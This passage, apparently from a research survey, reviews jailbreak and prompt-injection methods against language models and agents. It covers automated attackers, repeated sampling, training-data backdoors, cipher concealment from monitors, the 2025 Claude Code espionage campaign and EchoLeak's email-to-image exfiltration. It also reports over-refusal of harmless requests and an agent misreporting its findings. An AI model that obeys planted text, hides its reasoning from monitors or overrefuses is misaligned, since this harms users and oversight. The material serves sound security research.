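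Later results for transfer were weaker. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, found that suffixes developed on Vicuna worked for 57% of requests to GPT-3.5, but only 4% to a newer version of GPT-4 and none to Claude 2. They used different requests and a different measure of success, so the drop from Zou's figures doesn't exactly measure improvement. Unreadable suffixes are also easy for a filter to detect. Anyone with an open-weight model doesn't need transfer, though, because the gradients are available directly. Researchers can also include a defence in the loss and search for inputs that beat both the defence and the model, which makes the method useful for adaptive tests.

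### Models that attack models

Chao and colleagues wanted a stress test that needed less computation than GCG and less labor than writing jailbreaks by hand. Their method, PAIR, uses one language model to attack another without access to the target's parameters. The attacker model receives a goal and examples of persuasive approaches, such as role play or an appeal to authority. It writes a prompt, the target replies, and a third program, the judge, classifies the reply as a jailbreak or not. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, and writes another prompt.

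The researchers ran 30 of these conversations for each request, with up to three attempts in each, so a request took at most 90 queries, while GCG needed about 256,000. PAIR jailbroke Google's Gemini Pro on 73% of 100 harmful requests and GPT-4 on 48%, and its successful attacks on GPT-4 took an average of 24 queries. It succeeded on only 4% of requests with Llama-2, 3% with an early Claude model, and none with Claude 2. Its prompts were in ordinary language and transferred to other models better than suffixes did. Of the prompts that worked on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4.

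*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra et al., 2023) introduced TAP, an extension of PAIR. In each round, the attacker model writes several versions of each prompt, and an evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work. The program sends the rest to the target and, if none succeeds, keeps the highest-scoring ones for the next round. TAP jailbroke GPT-4 on 90% of requests with about 29 queries each, compared with 60% and 38 queries for PAIR.

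Mehrotra and colleagues then removed each feature in turn. Without branching, when the attacker model wrote only one version per round, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without the evaluator's pruning, success stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method, but the number of queries nearly doubled. Branching therefore accounted for most of the gain in success.

Several of these researchers worked at Robust Intelligence, an AI security company. They argued that keeping a model's details secret does not protect it, because black-box attacks work without those details. Such attacks also suit product testing, because a tester can run them on a finished application through the interface its customers use.

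The early success rates are now mostly of historical interest. In their 2026 survey, Mia and colleagues class PAIR and TAP as attacks on an agent's user interface, and list limited transfer to strongly safety-trained models as a common weakness of such attacks. They also conclude that a model that behaves well on plain harmful requests can still be vulnerable to jailbreaks, but their own experiments cover only two small open-weight models.

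### Repeated sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attack could work without any learning. A program makes random changes to a request, such as altering capital letters or scrambling characters, and sends the versions one after another until the model gives a harmful answer. With up to 10,000 versions per request, it succeeded on 89% of 159 requests for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet answered only 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unchanged. A hundred versions per request were enough to succeed on 50% of requests to GPT-4o, at a cost of about $9. The same approach worked with pictures of text and recorded speech.

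Both the random changes and the randomness in the model's output contributed to this success. With 500 tries, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unaltered ones, depending on the model. No particular change was responsible. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that a Best-of-N success rate is meaningful only if the tries differ. Sending the same prompt 100 times to a system with no randomness counts as one try.

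Hughes and colleagues also looked for a formula that would predict success with a large number of tries from a smaller test. Writing ASR for the attack success rate after N tries, they fitted a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

It predicted the final rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points when fitted to the first 1,000 tries. The success rate rises slowly because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose half the requests each succeed on 10% of tries and the other half on 0.1%. The overall success rate would be about 33% after 10 tries, 55% after 100 and 82% after 1,000. The easy requests succeed early, and most later progress comes from the hard ones.

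*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In its model, one altered version of a request succeeds with probability e^(−α − η/T), where α measures how strongly the target resists that request, η is a random obstacle that differs between versions, and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is. The exponent b would then increase slowly with the number of tries, so a fixed exponent estimated from a small test would understate the eventual risk. Hughes's forecasts were in fact too low for the models that proved easiest to break.

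Biroli's model successfully predicted results for 10,000 tries from tests with at most 100. But his experiments used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments added noise to the embeddings, which a customer of a closed service cannot do.

Best-of-N is a more realistic threat where nobody counts attempts. An operator who monitors its service has a fair chance of noticing thousands of garbled versions of one request and can suspend the account. Combining Best-of-N with other attacks makes it harder to notice because it then needs fewer attempts. When Hughes and colleagues put many examples of harmful answers before each request to Sonnet, the number of attempts needed for 74% success fell from 6,000 to 274.

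### Choosing attacks and training attackers

By 2026 so many jailbreaks were public that it was hard to choose among them. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) asked whether a non-expert could find the right one for a given model. They treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler has to try different machines to learn which pay best, but every try on a poor machine is wasted.

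One of their algorithms, EXP3, starts with an equal chance of choosing each of 70 jailbreaks, then raises the chance of choosing those that succeed. It gives extra weight to a success from a rarely chosen jailbreak so that it doesn't undervalue that method. It tries one jailbreak on each training request, which takes 9,036 queries, while testing every jailbreak on every request would take about 630,000.

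On average across 15 open-weight models, the best version succeeded on 97% of requests when it could try five jailbreaks on each. Part of that figure reflects easy requests, since the models answered 44% of all requests without a jailbreak. The value of the search is clearer for the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, where one of the strongest jailbreaks overall worked on only 6% of requests, while a bandit algorithm reached 49% with one try per request.

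An attacker can also learn the choice on a smaller model than the target. Preferences learned on the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma gave 87% success on the 27-billion version, only two points less than preferences learned on the larger model. Success was much lower in the one test on a closed commercial model, where preferences learned on a small Llama model gave 21% success on xAI's Grok. That trial was small, and its results varied with the settings and the time of day.

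Bandit algorithms choose among existing attacks, while reinforcement learning can train a model to write new ones. The attacker model writes a prompt, a judge converts the target's reply into a reward, and training makes high-reward prompts more likely. A trained attacker keeps what it has learned in its parameters, whereas PAIR's attacker model learns only within a conversation and starts over with each request.

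Training an attacker is difficult if the target refuses everything, because every prompt gets zero reward and there is no indication of which came closest to working. Mia and colleagues describe a method called TROJail, which addresses this by optimising whole conversations and rewarding progress along the way as well as the final result. They caution that researchers have often tested such attacks in controlled settings or on particular models, with little testing against defences. Shukla and colleagues consider bandit algorithms simpler and less computationally demanding than reinforcement learning. Developers can also use trained attackers, by retraining their agents on the attacks found.

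### Errors in judging success

All these methods depend on deciding whether an attack worked, and people can't read millions of replies. Early studies often checked for refusal phrases instead. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), for example, counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no expression from a list that included apologies and the word "illegal". This rule counts nonsense as a success and detailed instructions that mention they are illegal as a failure.

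Using a language model as the judge is better but still unreliable. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time but wrongly reported a jailbreak in 16% of the harmless cases. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, made that mistake in only 7% of the harmless cases but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. The researchers chose Llama Guard for their main experiments to avoid false alarms, so the success rates they published for PAIR may be too low.

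More recent judges also differ widely. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six on two sets of replies that people had labelled. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. The second set contained harder cases because it excluded outright refusals. On that set, people had labelled as failures about 35% of the replies that the judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used test set, counted as successes. Mu notes that the first set came from the team that built JADES, which may have favoured JADES, though it also performed best on the second.

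Repeated sampling magnifies a judge's errors. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one in 200 harmless replies, and its errors are independent. After 500 tries per request, it would report a success for about 92% of requests even if the target never gave a harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every reported jailbreak by hand. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can also learn to elicit replies that fool the judge instead of replies that contain harmful information.

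### Poisoning the training data

Data poisoning developed as a separate line of research. A poisoner adds a weakness to a model during training, whereas the attacks above look for weaknesses in a finished model. Zhou and colleagues call an attacker who controls training data or other model components a supply-chain attacker. This attacker typically aims to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Someone who publishes web pages that a developer later collects for training could try to plant a backdoor without seeing the model.

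*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and others, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each document, mixed into the training data, paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only about 0.00016% of its training text. Many researchers had assumed that a poisoner must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the attack harder as datasets grew.

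The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is far less dangerous than making an agent leak data or ignore its safety rules. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters and go through extensive further training, and the experiment did not establish whether 250 documents would be enough for them. A poisoner also has to get the documents past the developer's data filters, and someone must later put the trigger where the model will read it, which an outsider could do by email if the model runs an agent.

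## How do users jailbreak agents, and what do they gain?

Users jailbreak agents with much the same methods that work on chatbots. They lie about who they are or what they want, disguise the request, spread it over several messages, or alter a copy of the model until it stops refusing. A jailbroken agent can do work for them, such as sending messages or searching a company's network, whereas a jailbroken chatbot only gives them text. If the agent refuses at the end, the actions it has already taken are not undone. Researchers have seldom measured how much this adds to what a person could do anyway, and the amount varies widely from case to case.

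### False identities and disguised requests

In a role-play jailbreak, the user gives the model a character that has no rules, or sets the request inside a story. The model's training to follow instructions then competes with its training to refuse. The best-known character, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), appeared soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Newer products refuse many of these stock characters, and several recent attacks instead use stories that an honest user might also tell.

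One such story is a false claim of authority. Professionals and operators sometimes have permission to ask for things that the public may not, and a model has no good way to check credentials. In *Security Stress Test*, the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested this on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro by inventing a user with special authorisation. The attack took about 45 minutes to develop and succeeded 99.6% of the time. It required access to the system message, which a programmer who builds on the model usually has but a visitor to a chat website doesn't.

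Users can disguise a request in a form that refusal training doesn't cover. Mia and colleagues describe one attack that draws the sensitive words as pictures made of keyboard characters, and another that presents the request as unfinished program code. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues stranger ciphers submitted to Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. One turns each character of the question into a chess opening, and another scatters the question through the text of the US Constitution in rare scripts.

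### Requests spread over several messages

A user can spread a jailbreak over several messages. Crescendo, a method from 2024, begins with neutral questions and moves towards the harmful one in small steps. The model tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies, so a question it would refuse at the start can look like a minor addition by the tenth message.

Wang, Sycara and Xie (2026), in *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception*, changed this method by having the attacker stay close to the harmful subject from the beginning but give a respectable reason for asking, such as police work. A program then picks out part of the model's last reply that fits both the cover story and the real goal, and asks for more detail about it. The researchers report high success rates against GPT-5-thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

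Wang and colleagues aimed the attack at "safe completion", a training method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. Under this method, the model judges whether its own answer would be safe instead of judging the request, and it may offer a safe alternative when it declines. They found that the alternative was sometimes harmful, which they call para-jailbreaking. In their published example, GPT-5 declines to explain how to use laboratory tools for processing biological waste but lists specialised equipment and the reasons for it. The visible part of the list includes items such as freezers and centrifuges, so it is hard to tell how much an attacker would learn from it. A success rate that includes such answers depends heavily on what the judge counts as harmful.

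A user can hide a harmful goal by splitting the task into requests that each look ordinary. For example, a fraudster who wants to cheat pensioners might ask an agent to compile a list of members from a club's public website, then to draft a polite reminder about a bank appointment, and then to send a letter to everyone on a list. An office worker might ask for any of these. If the fraudster makes each request in a separate conversation, no context window contains the whole plan, and even a model with perfect judgement would have little reason to refuse. Mia and colleagues describe a version for agents called STAC, which uses a sequence of tool calls to produce a harmful result.

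A user can also give the model preparatory instructions before asking for anything harmful. In *Persona Attack*, Park, Ju and colleagues (2026) sent three such instructions and then a harmful question, testing the method mainly on GPT-4o and a small Llama model. In the most effective arrangement, the model refused 5% of 60 harmful requests and answered 88% in detail. When the researchers put the three instructions and the question in a single message, it refused 25% and answered 63% in detail. The researchers call the stored instructions "memory", but they are only the conversation history.

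If an agent keeps notes between sessions, this method can work across them. An instruction planted on Monday can stay in a database until a task on Friday retrieves it, and someone who reads only Friday's conversation will not see where it came from. Outsiders can poison the same notes to harm the user.

### Altering the model

Some users change the model instead of the request. They do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on their own examples, and OpenAI sold it as a service. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, removed most of its refusals. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the refusals somewhat, so a customer could weaken them unintentionally.

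A company may not catch every attack by inspecting the training examples that customers upload. Mia and colleagues list a 2025 attack that uses only harmless examples. The attacker first trains the model repeatedly to refuse about ten harmless questions, then trains it to answer them. As the model unlearns those refusals, it also stops refusing harmful questions. The attacker has to adjust the training for each model, and the resulting model may repeat itself.

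Nobody monitors what people do with their own copies of an open-weight model. The owner of a copy can fine-tune it, erase the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found, or write the opening words of any answer. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested the last method on a recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. When asked directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, the model complied 0.3% of the time. When the testers began its answers with one short, fixed piece of text, it complied with up to 99.4% of requests. At least one large model of 2026 evidently still has the shallow safety training that researchers described in 2024.

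Altering a private copy also helps the user because a company has no account to suspend and no log to read.

### When the output is an action

A refusal protects people only if it comes before the harmful action. Suppose a user tells an agent to get a former colleague fired. The agent finds her employer's address, writes a false complaint and sends it. It then identifies the request as harassment while writing its report to the user, and refuses to continue. A test that scores only the final message would count this as safe, even though the employer already has the complaint.

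In 2024 Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues published *AgentHarm*, a test of how agents respond to harmful requests. It contains 110 harmful tasks, or 440 with variations, in 11 categories that include fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The tools are simulated, so any emails the agent sends don't reach real people. Most tasks need several tool calls. The score reflects how much of the task the agent completes, so an agent that agrees to help but does the task badly scores low.

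Leading models of the time carried out many of these tasks without any jailbreak. GPT-4o scored about 48%, and a standard jailbreak text adapted for agents raised this to 73%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more careful, scoring about 14%, but the same text raised its score to 69%. The jailbroken agents could still finish tasks with many steps. Mia and colleagues point out that AgentHarm is limited to English and custom-made tools, and that it makes each request in a single message, so it does not test the gradual methods described above.

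In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) tested the same models as chatbots and as browser agents on 100 harmful behaviours. Models that refused a request in chat often attempted it in the browser. After people reworded the requests, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 behaviours, and one built on o1-preview, an early reasoning model, attempted 63. Some of these attempts might have failed on a real website.

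Both studies supported Lazar's warning that safety training for text might not carry over to actions. Their results are weak evidence about current agents, because companies have replaced every model involved.

Mia and colleagues ran more recent experiments, in 2026, on much smaller models. In their agent, Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, normally chose the tools and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the final answer. With no added defence, Llama gave harmful help on only 2.5% of 200 plain harmful requests. Nine known jailbreaks, tried on 50 harmful requests from another test set, succeeded 34% of the time on average.

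The success rates behind that average varied widely by attack. AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts through mutation and selection, succeeded on 76% of the requests. CodeChameleon, which hides the request in a programming task, succeeded on 62%, and a method that nests the request in layers of fiction succeeded on 42%. The suffix attack that Zou and colleagues popularized in 2023 never worked, so testing the agent with that attack alone would have made it seem secure.

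In further experiments, the researchers gave the agent AgentHarm tasks and used a language model to judge its plans, memory and tool use as well as its answers. AgenticRed, one of the attacks in the table, automatically evolves jailbreak prompts. TRACE breaks a harmful goal into steps and revises them in response to feedback.

| Condition | Harmful final answers | Unsafe plans | Unsafe tool interactions |
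|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 13.5% | 26.0% | 75.0% |
| AgenticRed | 25.0% | 35.1% | 60.6% |
| TRACE | 11.5% | 91.5% | 68.4% |
| TRACE, with a self-evaluation defence | 0.0% | 93.6% | 78.6% |

TRACE made nearly all of the plans unsafe, but the share of harmful answers only fell from 13.5% to 11.5%. (The percentages fit a set of 52 tasks, in which case the drop is a single task.) The self-evaluation defence then removed every harmful answer but left the plans as unsafe as before. MINJA, an attack that plants false memories through ordinary queries, had similar results. The agent retrieved a poisoned memory every time, and the judge rated 93% of its stored memory unsafe, yet only 17% of the final answers were harmful. With the defence, no final answers were harmful, but 96% of the memory was unsafe.

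So a clean final answer is poor evidence that an agent behaved well. The tool figures need more caution, because the jailbreaks can't be the cause of the high rate of unsafe use. The judge rated three quarters of the tool interactions unsafe when there was no attack, and both attacks in the table lowered that figure when the agent had no added defence. The agent may have been passing harmful requests on to a search tool. Qwen also used the tools before Llama had a chance to refuse, which would explain part of the pattern. Unsafe plans need caution too, since a plan does no harm unless it is carried out.

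### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model may comply but do the task badly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) called this loss of performance the "jailbreak tax". It is hard to measure on harmful requests, because few people can or should grade instructions for a weapon. They instead made models refuse harmless subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics, then jailbroke them and compared their scores with those of models that had not learned to refuse. According to Zhu and colleagues' account of the study, the loss was close to zero for fine-tuning and more than 90% for some attacks in which another model rewrites the request, such as PAIR and TAP.

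A high tax would comfort defenders. It would mean that an attacker who needs a complicated jailbreak to get past strong safeguards ends up with a much weaker assistant. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested whether this holds for more capable models. They ran 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, on five Claude models, using multiple-choice questions that mostly concern biology. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They defined the loss as:

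loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% on average, while Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the jailbreaks.

| Question set | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
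| Biological weapons knowledge | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Virology | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| DNA cloning problems | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Most of Opus's average loss comes from the cloning problems, where it lost about a quarter of its score. On the other four sets, the loss averaged about 3.5%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 also outscored Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model that was not jailbroken, on every set.

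Weaker models lose more accuracy largely because they can't decode the ciphers. When Zhu and colleagues read answers to the graduate-level questions, they found that success at decoding closely tracked success at answering, and that Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku could not. The loss also grew with the amount of text a jailbreak added. Accuracy fell more on questions that required several steps of reasoning than on questions of recall, although five question sets are too few to establish this firmly.

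An attacker may not need a cipher. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method, puts a string of text before the question to mislead Anthropic's safety classifiers and leaves the question unchanged. It reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less useful. That seems right for questions and answers, though the study has limits. It tested one company's models and used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The figures measure how much of a model's usefulness an attacker would keep if a jailbreak worked, but they don't measure how often jailbreaks work.

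For agents, however, jailbreaks seem to reduce performance. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave open-ended biology tasks to an agent that ran on a "helpful-only" version of Opus 4.6, and nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average. At first the agent decoded the request once and then worked in plain English, which a monitor could have read. The researchers therefore told it to write its reasoning and its instructions to other agents in cipher, but it did so in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the cipher.

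This seems to conflict with AgentHarm, where jailbroken agents stayed competent. The need for concealment probably explains much of the difference. A simple jailbreak text has to mislead the model only at the start, while a cipher that hides the agent's work from a monitor makes every step harder. Concealment can't explain the whole difference, since jailbreaks without ciphers also reduced the agent's performance by more than 10%. Zhu and colleagues add that a more skilled attacker might find versions that reduce performance less.

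### Who jailbreaks, and why

Much of what researchers know about jailbreakers comes from what jailbreakers post online. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *"Do Anything Now"*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that had appeared on Reddit, Discord, websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They sorted many of these into 131 groups of similar prompts, which they called "communities". They also found 28 accounts that had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Five of the prompts worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a user in 2023 could jailbreak a leading model by copying and pasting a prompt. The oldest of these five had been online for over 240 days.

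The prompts show how people jailbreak but rarely why. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with dozens of people who attack language models. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harm the models might do. The study describes the activity as non-malicious, which is fair for the people interviewed but may not apply to attackers in general, since criminals seldom volunteer for interviews.

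Some users jailbreak a model only to get an answer it should have given them anyway. The undefended Llama agent in Mia's experiments wholly or partly refused 8% of 250 harmless requests from a test set designed to catch over-refusal. A nurse who asks about fatal doses and gets a lecture instead of an answer may well try a jailbreak prompt from a forum. No one has published a count of how many jailbreakers have been wrongly refused in this way.

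Others want something from the company that runs the chatbot. In December 2023, visitors to a California Chevrolet dealer's website found that its assistant ran on ChatGPT. They had it write computer code at the dealer's expense, and one got it to agree to sell him a new car for a dollar. The dealer didn't honour the sale. These visitors mostly broke the rules of the dealer, as the chatbot's operator, rather than the model developer's safety rules.

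There are also reports of criminal use. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one person had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, while pretending to do authorised security testing. Hussain cites a later report that someone used the same agent to break into Mexican government systems and take data on more than 100 million people, but cautions that it remains unclear how much the model contributed in such cases.

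Fraud often requires no jailbreak. Anthropic's August report also described a bot that used Claude to write warm, fluent messages for romance scams. Any one of those messages would be innocent if an honest person sent it, so the model had little reason to refuse. In Hussain's surveillance tests, ChatGPT also often helped without a jailbreak. It gave substantive help on 33 of 55 plain requests and 40 of 55 jailbreak prompts. The two sets covered different scenarios, so the difference doesn't measure what jailbreaking added.

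### The 2025 espionage campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, is the most detailed account of a jailbroken agent in criminal use. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

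The hackers combined two of the methods described above. They told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests, and they split the attack into small technical tasks that looked routine when taken one at a time. Claude then did the following:

1. It mapped the target's computer systems and picked out the valuable ones.
2. It looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them.
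3. It collected passwords and used them to reach further systems.
4. It extracted data and sorted it by its likely value to an intelligence service.
5. It wrote up notes for the next stage.

The hackers chose the targets and approved the important steps. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with perhaps four to six human decisions per target, and that at its busiest it made requests faster than any human team could. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its claims.

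Outsiders can't verify much of this. Anthropic published no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own records, and security researchers criticised it for that. The company also has mixed interests, since the story embarrasses it but makes its product look powerful.

If the account is accurate, the jailbreak mainly saved labour. The group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools, which a state-sponsored team presumably already knew how to use. The jailbreak let it work on many targets at once with few people, which matters because the number of skilled staff limits how many organisations a spy agency can attack. But nothing in the account suggests that the group broke into anywhere it couldn't have reached by hand, given enough time.

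The group might also have used a model that anyone can download and alter, instead of deceiving Anthropic's. In 2025 that would probably have meant using a weaker agent, but the gap has since narrowed. TechInformed reports that when US and British government evaluators tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network, it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators had built the network to be vulnerable and given the model a way in, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could do the same to a well-defended company. Moonshot later released the model's weights. As downloadable models become more capable, attackers gain less by jailbreaking closed ones.

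### Mindgard and Moonshot's Kimi models

The other case involves no known victim. Mindgard, a British company that tests the security of AI systems, told the BBC that in July 2026 it had used a series of complex prompts to jailbreak two Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, which then gave advice on biological weapons and assassinations. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that once the jailbreak worked, a model would discuss any subject and offer unprompted suggestions on other dangerous ones. That would make the jailbreak universal.

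Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian report on the BBC's story, describes Mindgard's disclosure and Moonshot's response. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again about a week later. On 12 September it published a blog post that left out the essential details of the method. According to Mindgard, Moonshot replied only after the BBC had asked the company for comment. Moonshot told the BBC that it valued outside contributions and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. Aliyeva, in *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations*, adds that Moonshot opened an internal investigation.

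Moonshot also showed the BBC part of an email in which it told Mindgard that its model generally refused such requests at a high rate in internal tests. Even if that is true, it hardly addresses the complaint, because Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, refused nearly every direct request but complied almost every time when someone else wrote the start of its answer.

It is much less clear what an attacker would gain. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* offers a useful standard, which it calls uplift. A response provides uplift to the extent that it helps a person achieve something they couldn't have achieved without the model, or not as quickly or reliably. A response that sounds confident but is nonsense provides no uplift. Mindgard showed that the models broke their rules, but not that Kimi's advice would work in practice or that the models brought anyone closer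 to a weapon.

Mindgard is also confident that hackers could use a jailbroken Kimi K2.6 agent as a base for cyberattacks, because it would let them run code on its computing resources and connect to the internet. (Aliyeva credits this warning to Moonshot, apparently by mistake.) An attacker with a private copy of the model would have to pay for computers and hide where the attack came from. Someone who jailbroke the hosted version might get both the computers and the concealment from Moonshot, even if everything the model knew about hacking was already public.

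## How do outsiders hijack someone else's agent?

An outsider can hijack an agent without access to the user's account or computer. An email, a product review or a comment on a software project can be enough if the agent reads it while working for the user.

### Five steps, and a case that went through all of them

A typical hijack has five steps:

1. The outsider plants text where the agent may look.
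2. The agent fetches the text while working on a task for its user.
3. The model treats the text as an instruction, because it receives instructions and data in one sequence.
4. The agent acts with the user's permissions.
5. Data or money leaves the user's control.

EchoLeak is a well-documented example. Researchers at Aim Security found this flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email, files and chat messages. They reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and security databases list it as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

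The attack began with an email. Only a company's employees could use its Copilot, but anyone could email an employee, and Copilot could read the employee's mailbox.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email. It retrieves material that resembles the employee's question, so it would have retrieved a message on one subject for only a few questions. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on several common office subjects, such as staff leave. In their tests, Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics.

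Microsoft had a classifier meant to stop prompt injections before they reached the model. The email got past it by addressing its instructions to the employee and never mentioning AI. The model still followed the instructions, which were to provide the most sensitive information available. For Copilot, that meant anything in its context window, including internal documents and earlier messages. Ravia considers this the core of the attack, because an email from outside the company should not be able to direct the model to data from inside it. He calls this an "LLM scope violation".

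Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send email by itself. It could only answer the employee. But an answer can include an image, and the attacker's email got Copilot to put secret information into the image's web address.

The employee's browser loads images automatically, so it would send the address, with the secret in it, to the attacker's server. Two more safeguards should have prevented this. Copilot removed links to outside websites, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The browser accepted images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other addresses on request. The employee saw what looked like a broken image. The email had also told its "recipient" never to refer to it, so Copilot didn't list it as a source.

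Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Neither company knew of any customers harmed. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to take data from a commercial AI system. That description is generous, because EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers and its method had precedents. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw reported in the same product in February 2024, in which a planted email also made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July. The earlier attack required the victim to click the link, whereas EchoLeak only required the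 victim to ask Copilot a normal question. Willison (2025) considered EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and he calls the underlying weakness the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out.

### Places to plant text

Email lets an attacker choose the victim, and the message can stay in the mailbox until the agent reads it during a task. In June 2025, researchers reported ShadowLeak, an email attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and that users can connect to Gmail. Visually hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that contained the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the request came from the agent's own servers, so a victim's employer might have found no trace of it on the company's computers.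 The developers fixed the flaw in early August. Like EchoLeak, ShadowLeak was a research finding, not a campaign against real users.

An attacker who uses a web page usually can't choose the victim but may reach anyone whose agent visits the page. The attacker doesn't need a website, because shops, forums and phone apps publish text from strangers. *MobileProbe* (2026), a security test for agents that operate phone apps, includes a case in which the user asks for a content filter based on the keywords in a file, and a fake dialog box appears in the social app Mastodon. The attack succeeds if the agent accepts a suggestion in the dialog and adds a word that isn't in the file.

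Code repositories, where programmers store and discuss software online, attract attackers because coding agents can run commands on a developer's machine. On GitHub, the largest such site, strangers can comment on public projects, and an agent that reads their comments may also have access to the developer's private code. The Hacker News describes a May 2025 demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a public issue, GitHub's term for a problem report, made an agent read a private repository and leak its contents. In later tests, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot leaked their own secrets in response to text in issues and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. These attacks bypassed guardrails GitHub had added to stop them.

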